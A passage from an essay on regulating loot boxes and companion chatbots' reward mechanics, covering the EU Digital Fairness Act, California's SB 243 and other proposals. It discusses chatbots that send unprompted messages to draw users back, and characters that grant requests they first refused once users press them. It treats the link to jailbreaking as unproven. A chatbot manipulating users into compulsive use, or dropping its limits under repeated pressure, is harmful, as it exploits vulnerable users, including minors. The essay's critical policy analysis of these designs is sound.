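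Chinese law requires companies to publish loot-box odds, but that may not work much better. *Has the “ban” of loot boxes eliminated them from Belgian mobile games?* (Karhulahti, 2022) cites a study that found "suboptimal compliance" in China too.

Even full compliance might not change how players behave. Suppose a game states that each box has a 1% chance of containing a rare item. A player would need to buy 69 boxes for an even chance of getting one, and after 100 boxes there would still be a 37% chance of having none. Publishing the odds may put some people off, but the reward still comes after an unpredictable number of purchases.

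For companions, the effect of disclosure would depend on what the company published. A list of what earns points would let users follow the rules without experimenting. But disclosing that a character gives in to one refused request in five would give users a reason to keep asking.

### Newer rules and the EU's proposal

Some newer rules focus on children. In 2025 Brazil passed a law banning loot boxes in games that are aimed at minors or that minors are likely to play. Since September 2024, Australia has rated new games with paid loot boxes at least M. Games rated M are not recommended for under-15s, but under-15s can still buy them.

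The European Commission presented its Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Petrov (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*, explains that the act would stop games from selling loot boxes to under-18s in the EU, as well as items that give paying players an advantage. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text. Petrov says the biggest open question is how many games would count as aimed at minors. Steininger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, says the industry strongly opposes the proposal because it would regulate the core of the free-to-play business.

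CriticalPixel's *EU Draft Would Switch Off Loot Boxes for Minors* (2026) describes a leaked draft that would also have required companies to publish the odds for every game with paid random rewards. Enforcement could be stronger than in Belgium or the UK. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force.

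The evidence of harm behind the proposal is largely economic. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* cites a 2024 Commission review that put the cost of harmful online practices to EU consumers at at least €7.9 billion a year. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), the Commission's newer impact assessment estimates that the proposal could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of lost time. Both figures cover many practices, such as misleading subscriptions, so they don't show how much harm comes from loot boxes or features that encourage people to keep using a product.

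If the EU adopts an age limit and enforces it, researchers could compare players just under 18 with players just over 18. The two groups should be similar apart from their access to loot boxes. If the younger players gambled less in the months after turning 18 than earlier groups had at the same age, that would be much better evidence than the Belgian ban has produced.

### The clause that California dropped

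SB 243 was one of the first laws on companion chatbots and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the first with protections designed for minors. Its earliest versions, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from rewarding a minor "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". Companies would also have had to take such steps to stop it from prompting minors to use it more or reply more often. By the end of March 2025, this requirement protected users of all ages.

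The California Legislature's analysis *SB 243* describes the banned practice as a "variable reinforcement schedule", an idea from the psychology of learning. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* (2025) explains that the clause was a response to the "addictive nature" of conversations with companions.

*SB 243* (2025), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the example of a companion that sends unprompted messages such as "I miss you" to bring users back. That would reward people for checking the app, not for arguing with a refusal, so legislators don't seem to have been thinking of characters that give in when users press them.

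Most of the evidence in the committees' analyses also concerned other harms. The analyses described teenagers who had died by suicide or hurt themselves after becoming attached to chatbots, and cited use of about two hours a day on Character.AI. These are good reasons to worry about companions, but they don't show that unpredictable rewards were responsible.

The clause would have affected common companion features in different ways, and its wording leaves several cases uncertain:

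| Feature | Is the reward unpredictable? | Does it encourage more use? |
|---|---|---|
| An outfit that unlocks at a stated score, as with Ani | Probably not, though the points for each remark vary | Probably |
| A level that jumps without explanation, as in Paradot | Probably | Probably |
| A fixed reward for each day's visit | No | Yes |
| A random card draw, as in Linky | Yes, if a card from the app counts as a reward from the chatbot | Probably |
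| A character that gives in after a varying number of requests | Yes, if its reply counts as a reward | Unclear |

The first half of the clause targeted roughly what the learning experiments suggest would make people persist. A company could have complied with it by giving every unlock a fixed, published condition. The second half was so broad that it might have covered a character ending a message with a friendly question.

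Legislators removed the whole reward clause in the amendments of 4 September 2025. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the amended bill, lists several other protections that the amendments weakened but doesn't mention this one. Tech Oversight, a campaign group, withdrew its support over four changes, including the loss of independent audits, but the removal of the reward clause wasn't one of them. The industry coalition led by TechNet had concentrated on the definition of a companion, the notices, the audits and users' right to sue, so it is unclear who wanted the clause removed.

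California's October 2025 chatbot law has no provisions on rewards, levels or streaks. It requires companies to have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide, and to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if they might otherwise think it was human. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. They must take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit images for these users or directly telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct. This wording doesn't clearly cover explicit written role-play, and the law doesn't restrict unlock mechanics for adults.

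### Proposals about dependence

The KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed in September 2026, comes closer to regulating the simulated relationship itself. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that companions available to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors.

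An affection meter that unlocks intimacy would be an obvious target for this rule. But Roeingh asks how a company can test for a dependency that may take months to develop. A short test before release could find a levelling system but couldn't show whether users would become dependent on the character.

The Digital Fairness Act could affect adults' companions as well. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. According to Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), the leaked draft of the Digital Fairness Act covered AI systems that prolong use through simulated relationships. It would also let users switch off features that lead to compulsive or excessive use.

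Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". This could matter for apps that reward users' time more than their money, because regulators could object to a design that manipulates people into talking for longer, even if they never buy anything.

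In the United States, Representative Becca Balint introduced the Addictive Design Act in July 2026. IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026) reports that it would bar companies from giving minors access to chatbots with features including avatars, typing bubbles, the use of personal information from earlier conversations, and "requiring further engagement or payment to continue conversations". The last of these may not cover unlock mechanics, because a user at a low level can usually keep talking and only lacks access to some of the character's behaviour.

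Australia's government has proposed banning chatbots that try to create "emotional intimacy", and critics call the plan censorship, according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*. A company whose app has a level called "intimate" would find it hard to argue that the app doesn't try to create emotional intimacy.

None of these laws or proposals appears to be based on the idea that companion users go on to jailbreak other models. The stated concerns are dependence, compulsive use, lost money and time, self-harm, and minors' exposure to sexual content. Some of the rules also cover general assistants, because people can become attached to those too. To make this point, the Assembly committee cited a New York Times article about a woman, apparently Ayrin, who fell in love with ChatGPT. The committee did not use her story as evidence of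 how users get around a model's limits.

### What the companion app audit recommends

Rauh and colleagues audited five companion apps and read their terms and privacy policies. They found that regulators could act on many of the apps' problems under existing law. The makers of Linky and Nomi, for example, said they could use people's data for "any purpose", which conflicts with EU data protection rules. Italy's data protection authority has already fined Replika's maker €5 million over similar issues.

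They recommend that lawmakers use the Digital Fairness Act to add generative AI services, including companions, to the EU's list of unfair terms and practices. They also want app stores to have ways to protect customers from harmful services. They would classify services with significant potential to form relationships as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. Companies would have to assess the safety of such products before release and report serious incidents afterwards.

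The audit doesn't call for a ban on levels or affection meters, which is reasonable because it didn't test how levels affect users. It does raise the possibility that some designs already break the AI Act's ban on "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". A regulator could investigate that without a new law, but would have to decide when a reward becomes manipulative, and the audit's annotators disagreed about that.

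### Whether to act before there is proof

The main argument for acting early is that proof may take years and companies have little reason to look for it. After years of research on loot boxes, for example, it is still unclear how much gambling they cause. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that manipulative and addictive designs are a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement, and that companies have far more information and power than their customers. A company can see when each user earned an unlock and what they did next, but outside researchers usually can't.

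The American Academy of Pediatrics, California, made a related argument for California's clause. The Senate committee quotes it as saying that companies had long used variable rewards elsewhere to increase engagement, often harming mental health. On this view, regulators don't need to wait for separate proof about each new product. The analogy fits random card draws in companion apps better than affection meters.

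The harm a mistaken rule would do also matters. If an app had to replace random rewards with fixed ones, users could still talk to the same character and see the same content, though they would lose some excitement and the company might lose some money. Those losses seem worth accepting if the rule protects even a few people from compulsive use. A ban on all unlocks or all romantic characters would take much more away from users.

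The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the clause partly on behalf of adults. It argued that chatbot addiction was not clearly serious enough to justify stopping everyone from using chatbots this way, and that the clause would violate the constitutional right to free speech. The argument is strongest for games with clear rules, because an adult who enjoys slowly winning over a fictional character knows what they are choosing. It is weaker when the app hides what earns a reward. Age limits would avoid much of this objection, but companies would have to find out which users are minors.

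The ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects more broadly to the EU's proposal. It says there is no clinical evidence that the features it covers cause addiction, and that defining them by "compulsive" or "excessive" use could classify books and television as addictive too. A feature could still harm people without causing a recognised disorder, for example by making them lose sleep or money. But the criticism of the definition is fair, because the time someone spends with a companion doesn't show why they use it. Someone may use one for five hours a day because of its rewards, because they are lonely, or because they like the stories.

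*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an off switch for addictive features as part of the EU's published proposal. The switch would ban nothing and leave the choice to adults, but it would mostly help people who already want to cut down. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticises the proposal for leaving too much of the work to users.

The case for a new rule restricting unlock mechanics to prevent jailbreaking is weak. Nobody has shown that these mechanics make people push the limits of other models, and a restriction could backfire if companies replaced the mechanics with unreliable filters or if users turned to general assistants.

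A narrower rule would carry less risk. It could require companies to state what unlocks each stage and to ensure that a character doesn't grant a request it has just declined merely because the user repeats it. The second requirement would need an exception for playful reluctance that the user has asked for, and regulators could check compliance by sending the same request several times. In the EU, such a rule might not need a new law later, because the Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission add to its list of banned interface designs as evidence emerges.
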